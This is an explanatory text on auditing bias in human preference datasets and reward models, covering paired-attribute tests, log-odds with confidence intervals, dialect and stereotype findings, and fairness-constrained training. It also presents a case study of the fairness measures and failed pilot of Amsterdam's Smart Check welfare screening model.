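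The researchers first tried this on artificial data made from simple rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, and the program often recovered lists close to those rules. They then tested for possible biases in about 13,000 real choices. Judges chose the answer that the program classed as overly long 57% of the time on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and 58% in PRISM. They also tended to favour numbered lists.

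The same program produced separate lists for two groups of PRISM participants born in different regions. One group seemed to like concise answers and the other often wanted more detail. These lists came from only 30 and 80 pairs. The researchers warn that several lists can explain the same choices equally well, so someone could pick whichever supports a prejudice about a group.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measure how strongly a dataset rewards traits that the auditor names in advance. A language model decides which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, and the program calculates

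strength = (2 × share of choices that favour the trait − 1) × share of pairs where the trait applies

If a trait applies to 40% of pairs and judges favour it in 70% of those and reject it in 30%, its strength is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16. A negative strength means judges tend to reject the trait. On Chatbot Arena, the strongest traits were structured formatting (0.17) and longer answers (0.16), ahead of factual accuracy (0.11). Admitting uncertainty scored −0.05.

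The measure can also compare different kinds of judges on the same answers. In MultiPref, a dataset with several judges for every pair, the strength of the preference for longer answers was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of experts' choices, 0.37 in both sets of non-experts' choices, and 0.38 in the choices of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. Replacing the human raters with this AI judge would therefore have rewarded length slightly more.

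Simple counts are a useful check on such descriptions. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the preferred answers in its data averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940. Saying that those judges preferred longer answers would be accurate, but the difference is less than 2%.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) look for patterns in human feedback before describing them in words. For each pair of answers, their program converts both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network learns 32 features that can describe most of these differences, using about four for any one pair. A language model then reads examples of each feature and writes a short description, which the researchers check against 300 other pairs. Finally,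 they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in its chance of winning, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and safety ratings) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
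| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment (value-related conversations) | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

Many of the refusals that lost on Chatbot Arena were proper responses to requests for sexual or otherwise harmful material. A reward model trained on these choices picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would have scored 25%. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2% with no clear loss on other tests. An auditor can therefore use a description to find and correct particular choices, but someone still has to decide that the judges were wrong.

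The description of the sustainability result is easy to misread as hostility to environmentalism, though 75% of the judges described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the rejected answers often raised sustainability where it was irrelevant, such as in reply to a request for stylish outfits for a formal event. A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant.

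Movva and colleagues also distinguish the preferences that judges express from those a dataset can measure. If the two answers in every pair are equally religious, the choices cannot show whether judges favour religious answers. Similarly, the kidney survey never mentioned race, so no analysis of its answers could find a direct preference about race, however prejudiced the participants were. Before concluding that a dataset is free of some prejudice, an auditor should check that its pairs differ in the relevant way.

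Even a good description covers only part of what a reward model learns. Across five datasets, the features captured an average of 67% of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. The method can also miss whether an answer is correct or suits the request, because it compares the answers without using the question.

### A list of principles is not yet a rule

If a list of principles favours both concise and detailed answers, it does not specify how to choose when the two conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by applying the same lists in different ways. In one version, a language model read the whole list and picked an answer. In another, each principle counted as one vote and the majority decided. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, compared with 50%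 expected by chance. Different language models also interpreted the principles differently. When two models both treated a principle as applicable, they agreed 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with 81% for repeated runs of the same model.

Rewriting vague principles and dropping weak ones raised agreement between the two ways of applying a list to 78%. The improved lists still predicted only about 65% of the judges' choices. An organisation that publishes such a list as an account of its system leaves much of the system's behaviour unexplained. An auditor should ask which model applied the list and how it did so.

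Some of the unexplained choices may follow no stable principle. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar requests that the same person had rated. The typical PRISM participant gave scores at least 15 points apart in more than half of their pairs. Some of these differences may be justified because the requests are not identical, but others are probably noise that no description could explain.

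To separate one judge's inconsistency from a real disagreement between groups, an auditor needs several people's answers to the same question and a record of who gave each answer. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few datasets have both. PRISM assigns only one participant to each conversation. HelpSteer2, another widely used dataset, publishes combined scores without identifying the judges. MultiPref keeps separate labels from two crowdworkers and two experts for each of its 10,461 comparisons, so an auditor can at least check whether the two kinds of judges have different preferences.

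## Changing one attribute and comparing the scores

An auditor with no access to a system's weights or training data can still submit pairs of cases and compare their scores. At St George's, Collier needed only one pair because the program followed fixed rules. A name may change a reward model's score for one text but not for another, so testing a reward model takes many pairs.

### From pairs to log-odds

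In a paired test, the auditor writes each case in two versions, a and b, that are identical except for one attribute. The auditor runs both through the system, counts how often each version scores higher, and calculates

log-odds = log (p_a / p_b)

where p_a is the share of pairs that version a won and p_b is the share that version b won. The result is zero if each version won half the time, positive if a won more often and negative if b did. A 60–40 split gives log-odds of about 0.4, and a 73–27 split gives about 1.

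In an invented example, a housing office uses a model to score letters from applicants. An auditor makes two copies of each of 240 letters, signing one with a British-sounding name and the other with a foreign-sounding one. The copy with the British-sounding name scores higher in 140 pairs and the other copy in 100, so the log-odds of the British-sounding name scoring higher are log(140/100), or 0.34. The standard error is √(1/140 + 1/100), or about 0.13, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.08 to 0.59. The interval excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

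If the auditor had copied only 24 letters and the split between the names had been 14 to 10, the log-odds would still be 0.34, but the interval would run from −0.48 to 1.15. With 240 letters, the closest split whose interval excludes zero is 136 to 104.

This formula treats every pair as independent evidence. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) uses the bootstrap, which is more flexible. A computer draws 240 pairs at random from the original 240, allowing repeats, and recalculates the log-odds. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When several pairs concern the same occupation, the computer can draw whole occupations instead, because two pairs about surgeons are not fully independent.

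### Why auditors count wins

Counting wins ignores how far apart the two scores are, which helps when comparing reward models because they have no common scale. If a developer multiplied every score by 1,000, the same answers would win, but every gap would be 1,000 times larger. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that changing "he" to "she" moved Eurus-RM-7B's scores by an average of 27 points for each occupation, and ArmoRM-8B's by 0.002. They attribute this to the models' different scales rather than to a difference in bias.

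Score gaps are still useful within one model. A model that always scored the male version 0.001 higher would have an extreme win rate, but an advantage that small might never change which of two answers with different content scores higher. An auditor can check this by comparing the gap within pairs to the usual gap between different answers to the same request.

Scores for different requests are also hard to compare, even within one model, because the model is trained only on comparisons between answers to the same request. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, changed the person mentioned in the request but not the answer. The reward model scored the answer higher for a white person than for a black person in 69.0% of comparisons, and higher for a man than for a woman in 73.8%.

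The advantage was larger for answers that a language model had originally written for the white or male version of the request, so it could change which answer scored highest, whereas an equal gain for every answer would not. Demir and colleagues therefore recommend scoring both answers under the same request, after changing words such as "he" and "she" to match.

### Two varieties of English

*Rejected Dialects* used paired tests to compare African American Language with White Mainstream English, the variety that most Americans regard as standard. African American Language, which other researchers call African American English, is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation.

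The researchers started from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark in which each item has a request, a better answer and a worse one. They removed programming questions, since translation would break the code, and kept 1,843 items. A program then rewrote the requests and answers in African American Language, using ten grammar rules, such as leaving out "is", and ten rules for spelling words as they sound. Speakers of the language had checked the rules in earlier work.

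All 17 reward models were worse at picking the better answer in African American Language than in mainstream English. Their accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 in the worst cases, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One item asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. One model gave the higher score to a refusal when the item was in mainstream English, but to an answer that supplied a PIN when it was in African American Language.

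The researchers also compared the two versions of each answer. Every model gave the mainstream version higher scores, even when the request was in African American Language. The effect sizes were between 0.44 and 1.03 (by convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large). Training a chatbot with these models would therefore push it to reply in mainstream English whichever variety the user wrote in.

It is debatable whether a chatbot should copy its user's dialect. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot less trustworthy if it used the dialect than if it used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because a user who writes in dialect still wants the better answer.

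The finding of lower scores also depends on the translation program. On 2,365 further pairs, mostly tweets in African American Language that people had rewritten in mainstream English, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no clear preference. Tweets differ from the texts reward models learn from, which are replies to requests. Either this mismatch or the artificial translations could explain why the results differ.

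A later study, *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), also found no uniform penalty. It gave ten reward models reasoning problems with their correct answers in both standard English and African American Language. Eight models had a significant preference for one variety, but the effects were small and depended on the task. On average, the models scored standard English higher in algorithm problems and African American Language higher in logic and planning problems.

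### Stereotypes that cancel out

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models, including some chatbots whose training lets them serve as reward models. One of their tests, StereoSet, gives a short context and a choice of sentences to follow it. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", the stereotypical sentence is "He came here illegally" and the anti-stereotypical one is "He is a legal citizen". The table gives the log-odds for five highly rated models on 2,123 such pairs. A positive number means the model usually scored the anti-stereotypical sentence higher.

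| Model | All pairs | Gender | Occupation | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | −0.04 | −0.56 | −0.32 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| ArmoRM-8B | −0.17 | −0.69 | −0.44 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| INF-ORM-70B | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.44 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.37 | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | −0.21 | −0.58 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.31 |

Skywork-8B scored the anti-stereotypical sentence higher in about 57% of the pairs about race but only 36% of those about gender. These opposite tendencies nearly cancel, so the model looks almost neutral overall. The results for religion are less certain because they rest on 78 pairs, and only InternLM2-7B's interval excludes zero.

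The pattern for gender and occupation extends beyond these five. Of the study's 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 occupational ones, while none significantly favoured the opposite. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven the anti-stereotype.

The other test, WinoGender, changes a pronoun in sentences such as "The technician told the customer that he could pay with cash." Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 176 of 240 pairs, which gives log-odds of −1.01 for female over male, with an interval from −1.31 to −0.73. Eurus-RM-7B (log-odds of 0.60) and InternLM2-7B (0.42) scored the female version higher more often, and the other two models showed no clear difference.

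Among the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, benchmark score was almost unrelated to the size of the gender bias on WinoGender (rank correlation −0.09). Higher-scoring models did avoid racial (0.56) and religious (0.52) stereotypes more often. This pattern seems to reflect which language models the developers started from, since the correlations disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models within the same family.

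### Raters or the underlying model?

A reward model's bias could come from the text its underlying language model first learned from or from the human comparisons that developers added. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two sources. They trained reward models on public collections of comparisons, including one based on Reddit users' votes. They then put a short statement, such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man", in front of otherwise identical answers.

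One reward model, trained on answers to legal questions, scored the woman's version above the man's in about 90% of pairs and above the plain answer in 99%. It also scored "I am black" above "I am white" in 79% of pairs. The statements could outweigh the content of an answer. When the researchers added "I am a woman" to only the worse answer, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points from about 79%.

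The researchers started from seven language models whose preferences differed before training. One strongly favoured "white" over "Hispanic", for instance, and another did the reverse. After training on the Reddit votes, they all tended to favour "woman" and "black", although the racial pattern was less consistent. Models trained on a different collection, of machine-written answers, tended to favour "white" over "black". Kumar and colleagues conclude that the bias comes largely from the comparisons used in training.

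The experiment does not show that Reddit users favour women or black people. The models trained on their votes gave the plain answer the lowest score, so part of the effect may be a general preference for answers that sound personal. The researchers acknowledge that real answers rarely begin with such statements.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reaches a different conclusion about broader values. The researchers trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. They asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word, and ranked every word in the models' vocabularies by its score as an answer. Words about achievement and independence, such as "success", ranked higher with the Llama version, and words about relationships, such as "love", ranked higher with the Gemma version. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank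 during the first third of training but then persisted.

About 100,000 comparisons were enough to remove most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both. These differences are in values, not prejudices against a group, so they do not contradict the findings of Kumar and colleagues. Together, the two studies suggest that comparisons can override the underlying model's original leanings when they consistently favour one kind of answer, but that those leanings remain where the comparisons provide little information.

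Neither the comparisons nor the starting model fully explains a system's bias. The developers of INF-ORM-70B adapted the comparisons used for Skywork-8B and started from a related language model, yet only Skywork-8B had a clear preference for male pronouns. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suspect that the direction of gender bias depends largely on the individual training run. To find the origin of a particular bias, a developer can train several models, changing the comparisons in some and the starting model in others, and repeat the paired test on each.

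### Pairs that differ in more than the attribute

A paired test isolates an attribute only if nothing else changes with it. Translating a text into another dialect can also alter its tone or make it sound unnatural. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that sentiment labels changed with the dialect in 15% to 53% of pairs. Either an unfair system or a poor translation could produce that result, and the study introduces a measure designed to separate the two.

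Changing even a pronoun can require other changes to the sentence. In 34 of the 240 WinoGender pairs, replacing "she" with "they" also turns "was" into "were". ArmoRM-8B scored the neutral version higher in 71% of those pairs but in only 50% of the rest, so part of its apparent bias towards neutral language came from the change of verb. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found this by analysing the 34 pairs separately, and any auditor can do the same with a subset they suspect.

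An auditor can also add a third version with a change unrelated to the attribute. Elle did this when testing language models on reasoning problems. Their accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points when the problems were in African American Language, but by no more than 1.2 points when the researcher altered letters at random or translated the problems into other languages. Unusual text alone therefore does not explain the full loss.

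### Attributes that cannot be changed alone

Race affects where people live, which schools they attend and how others treat them, so it is unclear what an otherwise identical applicant of another race would be like. Changing the applicant's name is an imperfect substitute for changing their race, because a name can also suggest a social class, an age or a country of birth. Pictures have the same problem. Abdel Magid and colleagues, who scored matched images of people from different groups, say that perfectly controlled pairs do not exist.

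A system responds to signals in its input, and an auditor can change those one at a time. The program at St George's inferred race from names and birthplaces, so changing them tested exactly what it did. For a chatbot's reward model, the relevant signal may be a dialect or a phrase such as "as a black woman". The auditor should describe the result as a response to that signal and, where possible, use many different names so that the result doesn't depend on the associations of any one name.

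A paired test does not detect bias that works through proxies the auditor leaves unchanged. A hypothetical hospital whose rule penalised an illness more common in one group would pass a paired test on group membership, because the group was not an input, yet it would still treat more patients from one group than from the other.

Some attributes should change the answer. A question about cancer screening may need different advice for men and women, and a reward model that ignored the difference would be worse. Demir and colleagues worked with experts to sort their pairs into those where the answer should stay the same, those where it should differ, and those where either is acceptable. They concede that people can contest these labels, so an auditor should publish them with the results.

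### Tests that disagree about the same model

ArmoRM-8B showed almost no gender bias on WinoGender, with log-odds of 0.03, but on StereoSet it favoured gender stereotypes more strongly than any of the other four models in the table. Of the six reward models with no clear preference on WinoGender, three significantly favoured gender stereotypes on StereoSet.

The two tests measure different things, so both results can be right. WinoGender's overall figure shows whether a model favours one pronoun across all jobs. A model that preferred "he" for surgeons and "she" for nurses could score zero on it and still fail a test of stereotypes. It is sensible to choose a test that matches the harm in question and to report results by category.

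Part of the disagreement is less meaningful because it depends on how the test is run. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed 9–32% of the individual WinoGender decisions and moved Skywork-8B's log-odds from −1.01 to −0.44. Scoring the same texts again in batches of a different size changed 2–20% of decisions, because of tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic. A confidence interval based on one wording and one run misses both sources of error. An auditor should therefore repeat the test with several wordings and disregard small effects that do not appear consistently.

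### Avoiding a stereotype with an irrelevant answer

A model can avoid stereotypes by giving higher scores to irrelevant answers. To check for this, Ghazaryan and Dönmez paired each stereotypical sentence with an irrelevant one, such as "The knee was bruised" after the sentence about the professor. Four of the five models scored the stereotypical but relevant sentence higher in 87–95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which had avoided stereotypes best, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs.

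OffsetBias-8B, whose developers trained it on data designed to remove biases, was an even clearer case. Its log-odds on StereoSet were 0.87 for race and 1.00 for religion, better than any model in the table, but it scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 69% of pairs. If a developer used such a model to choose the best of several generated answers, it might reject relevant ones.

The irrelevant sentences were shorter on average, but using irrelevant sentences of matching length did not remove the effect. The wording of the task mattered much more. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez asked for one more sentence of the same text, InternLM2-7B strongly favoured the relevant sentence, as the other four models did. Its overall preference for anti-stereotypical sentences also disappeared, with log-odds falling from 0.37 to −0.22. Its good result on stereotypes therefore depended on a format that did not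 make the task clear. Including irrelevant answers in a test takes little effort and would expose such cases.

### Repairing the reward model

Kumar and colleagues tried a simple fix. They made three copies of every training comparison, added randomly chosen statements such as "I am a man" to the answers, and kept the original label so that the new model would learn to ignore the statements. The statements then affected the model's accuracy much less, and its accuracy without them barely changed. Training with statements about race also gave some protection against statements about gender.

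Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, instead add a fairness requirement to the training itself. For each comparison, the reward model gives a probability that the answer the rater preferred is the better one. Let q_i be the average of these probabilities for group i. The simplest version of the method, which they call demographic parity, requires

|q_1 − q_i| ≤ γ

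for every other group i, where γ is a tolerance that the developer sets. If the average is 0.80 for group 1 and 0.70 for group 2, and γ is 0.02, the model fails. Training then increases a penalty for the gap until the model closes it or the permitted penalty runs out. Comparing every group with group 1 keeps the work manageable, since ten groups need nine comparisons instead of 45.

A second version, equalised odds, applies the requirement separately to comparisons the model gets right and those it gets wrong. A third applies it only among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age in advice about education. Choi and colleagues call this counterfactual fairness, though the term usually means that a person would get the same result if only their protected attribute were different.

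None of the three versions requires a model to pass a paired test. Suppose a reward model adds five points to every answer about a man. When a rater compares two answers about the same man, both gain five points, so the probability and the averages stay the same. Changing "he" to "she" in one answer would reveal the bias. The three versions are better suited to a problem like the loss of accuracy in African American Language, where a model matches raters' preferences less well for one group.

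Choi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the remaining gap is no larger than the tolerance plus three error terms. The first depends on how precisely each round of training finds the best model, and the second shrinks as the number of rounds grows. The third shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving this term takes four times as much data from that group. They also prove that a chatbot trained with the constrained reward model will be no less fair than one trained with an ordinary reward model, apart from a small error, but they do not prove that it will be fairer.

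They trained reward models on PRISM, starting from three small language models, and used these reward models to choose answers in BBQ, the test of stereotypes described earlier. The table shows the bias scores on questions that don't give enough information to answer. A score of zero means no bias.

| Starting model | Original model | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness |
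|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Bias fell in every case, and accuracy on these questions changed by between −1.3 and +4.4 percentage points. But the comparison is with the original language models, not with reward models trained on PRISM without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from PRISM itself. The original figure for Gemma, which improved most, also comes from published results rather than the researchers' own test. In another experiment, the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of ten replies to prompts about different groups. Compared with each model's ordinary replies, the most effective constraint cut toxicity scores by 81% for Gemma but by less than 10% for the other two models.

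The method needs a group label for every comparison, unlike the simpler repair by Kumar and colleagues. The label may describe the user or a person mentioned in the request. Developers can collect it directly, as PRISM did, or have a model infer it from the text. If a model infers it, the mathematical guarantee applies to the inferred groups. If that model mistakes many black users for white ones, the averages could look equal while the reward model is still less accurate for black users. Developers also have to decide which attributes may matter and which must not, and the guarantee means little if the smallest group has too few people.

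## Comparing results across groups

A paired test uses cases that the auditor has written or altered, so it can't show how often a system is wrong about the real people it scores. To find that out, an auditor collects the system's results on real cases, sorts them by group and compares the rates. An auditor can compare several different rates, and one can suggest bias against a group while another suggests bias in its favour. The city of Amsterdam had this problem with a model it built to screen welfare applications, despite taking unusual care to make it fair.

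### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no evidence of wrongdoing.

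In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those they investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, the last because they might have acted as a proxy. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

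Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model through a public records request. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement known to Lighthouse Reports. The arrangement required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all its own earlier results, but the journalists saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

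### Four measures of the same model

A model that flags people for investigation produces a false positive when it flags someone who does not need investigating, and a false negative when it passes over someone who does. Auditors count the mistakes and correct decisions in each group, then divide one count by another. The table gives four of the resulting measures, which Lighthouse Reports calculated for the city's first model.

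| Measure | Calculation | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags / everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share wrongly flagged | Wrong flags / everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags / everyone who should not be flagged | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | Wrong flags / all flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |

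The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the last, where a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

Different measures matter to different people. An applicant with nothing to hide cares about the false positive rate, which was 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. An investigator who opens a flagged file cares about the chance that it will be a waste of time, which was one in three for non-Dutch applicants and two in five for Dutch ones. People could therefore cite correct figures to claim either that the model discriminated against non-Dutch applicants or the opposite.

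### Why the measures conflict

The four percentages are enough to work out what happened to every 1,000 applicants from each group.

| Out of 1,000 applicants | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Needed investigating, and the model flagged them | 354 | 209 |
| Needed investigating, but the model passed over them | 243 | 261 |
| Did not need investigating, but the model flagged them | 177 | 137 |
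| Did not need investigating, and the model passed over them | 226 | 393 |

The officials who judged the files decided that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants needed investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants. This share is called the group's base rate. A high base rate gives the model more people to flag correctly, so the 177 wrong flags on non-Dutch applicants are a small part of all the flags on that group. It also leaves fewer people who did not need investigating. The model wrongly flagged 177 of the 403 such people in the non-Dutch group, compared with 137 of 530 in the Dutch group.

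These base rates are much higher than any in the city's normal work, where caseworkers flagged only about 7% of claimants. They are closer to those in the training data, where more than half of the cases were worth investigating. The figures therefore illustrate well how the measures behave, but they are a poor guide to how often people in Amsterdam make mistakes on their applications.

The conflict follows from a short formula. Let b be a group's base rate, w the share of its flags that are wrong, and t the share of people needing investigation whom the model flags. Then

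false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × w/(1 − w) × t

The formula multiplies three ratios: people who need investigating to people who don't, wrong flags to right flags, and right flags to people who need investigating. Right flags and people who need investigating cancel out, leaving the ratio of wrong flags to people who don't need investigating. This ratio is 0.44 for non-Dutch applicants (1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59) and 0.26 for Dutch applicants (0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44).

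If two groups have different base rates but the same w and t, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. Apart from those exceptions, a developer can make any two of the three quantities equal across the groups, but the third will then differ. For instance, Smart Check could have had the same false positive rate and the same share of wrong flags in both groups if it had caught 67% of the Dutch applicants who needed investigating and 40% of the non-Dutch ones.

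A more accurate model wrongly flags fewer people in every group, so it can narrow several gaps between groups at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. But no model can close every gap while base rates differ. Even a version of Smart Check that made no mistakes would have flagged 60% of one group and 47% of the other.

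### The measure Amsterdam chose

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) includes a decision tree, taken from researchers at the University of Chicago, that helps city staff choose a fairness measure. Staff first decide whether to compare how often a system selects people from each group or how often it makes mistakes about them. If they choose mistakes and trust the labels, they decide whether the system helps the people it selects or may harm them. The concern is overlooking people who qualify if a model awards subsidies, and selecting innocent people if it looks for fraud. For the fraud model, staff then decide whether to measure wrong selections as a share of everyone in a group, of the people selected, or of the people who should not have been selected.

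For Smart Check, the city chose to compare the share of everyone in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Officials were concerned about how needless investigations affect people and wanted that burden shared equally across groups. They rejected comparing the share of each group's flags that were wrong because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

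The city's chosen measure is also easier to calculate, because it requires only the size of each group and a check of the people flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would need to know how many of the people the model did not flag would have been cleared by an investigation, and it could only be sure of this by investigating them. The City of Amsterdam recommends the chosen measure in the handbook for cases where this information is missing.

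The city's measure falls as a group's base rate rises, because there are fewer innocent people to flag. Non-Dutch applicants look 29% worse off than Dutch ones by this measure and 70% worse off by the false positive rate. The city would have met its target by cutting the non-Dutch figure from 17.68% to the Dutch figure of 13.70%. If nothing else had changed, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch one.

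### Reweighting the old investigations

The city tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The developers reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality. They gave more weight to Western applicants whose files were worth investigating and to non-Western applicants whose files were not, and less weight to the other two combinations. Here is a simple version with invented numbers, for 100 files from each group.

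| | Worth investigating | Not worth investigating |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 40 files × 1.25 = 50 | 60 files × 0.83 = 50 |
| Non-Western | 60 files × 0.83 = 50 | 40 files × 1.25 = 50 |

After reweighting, half of each group appears to need investigating. The model still has no data on anyone's nationality, but facts common among non-Western applicants, such as a recent change of address, now look less suspicious.

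Reweighting treats the whole difference between the groups as something the model should not learn, without identifying or changing any wrong labels. That is reasonable if the difference came from prejudice in the old investigations. But if one group made more mistakes on its forms, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, reweighting stops the model from learning a real difference and makes its predictions less accurate.

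The repair worked by the city's chosen measure, as the new model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, describes the model as treating groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

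The results were worse on other measures and for other groups. As the gap in false positives shrank, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The bias against men, which the developers had not tried to correct, remained. The original model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not know this, because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

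Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about such effects in a letter to officials. He argued that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Officials could keep dividing groups in this way, but each group would soon have too few people to measure anything.

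### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. Its biases had reversed. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

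The excess of flags is probably due to the threshold of 0.56, which Lighthouse Reports suggests was too low because the share of cases worth investigating was much higher in the training data than in real life. If half of the training cases were worth investigating and the model's scores were accurate there, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a case was worth investigating. If only 7% of real applications need investigating, the chance for the same file would be about 9%. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

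The reversal of the biases is harder to explain. The 2023 applicants may have differed from those in 2021, in which case weights that balanced one set of applications would not balance the other. The reversal may also be partly due to chance. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of the women and 9% of the men. The women's rate is 22% higher, but the gap of two percentage points has a margin of error of about three points. If the rates were 30.5% and 25%, the relative difference would be the same, but the gap of 5.5 points would exceed its margin of 4.4, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. An auditor should therefore publish the number of people behind each percentage, as well as the ratio.

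Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. This would have shown whether the new gaps were stable, but it would also have subjected more people to investigation by the model. He conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model was free of discrimination.

Accounts of the pilot differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each one alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody knows whether caseworkers would have treated the 2023 applicants more fairly.

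### A model that did not copy its source

The city had measured its caseworkers' bias before the pilot, which few organisations do. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

In Amsterdam, caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch nationals.

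| Who did the screening | More often wrongly flagged, by sex | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
| First model | Men | Non-Dutch |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women | Dutch |

The first model's biases were the opposite of the caseworkers', so it had not simply copied their judgements. Rambachan and Roth's theory of bias reversal would explain the difference if caseworkers had sent too many Dutch applicants to investigators and the model had learned from what the investigations found.

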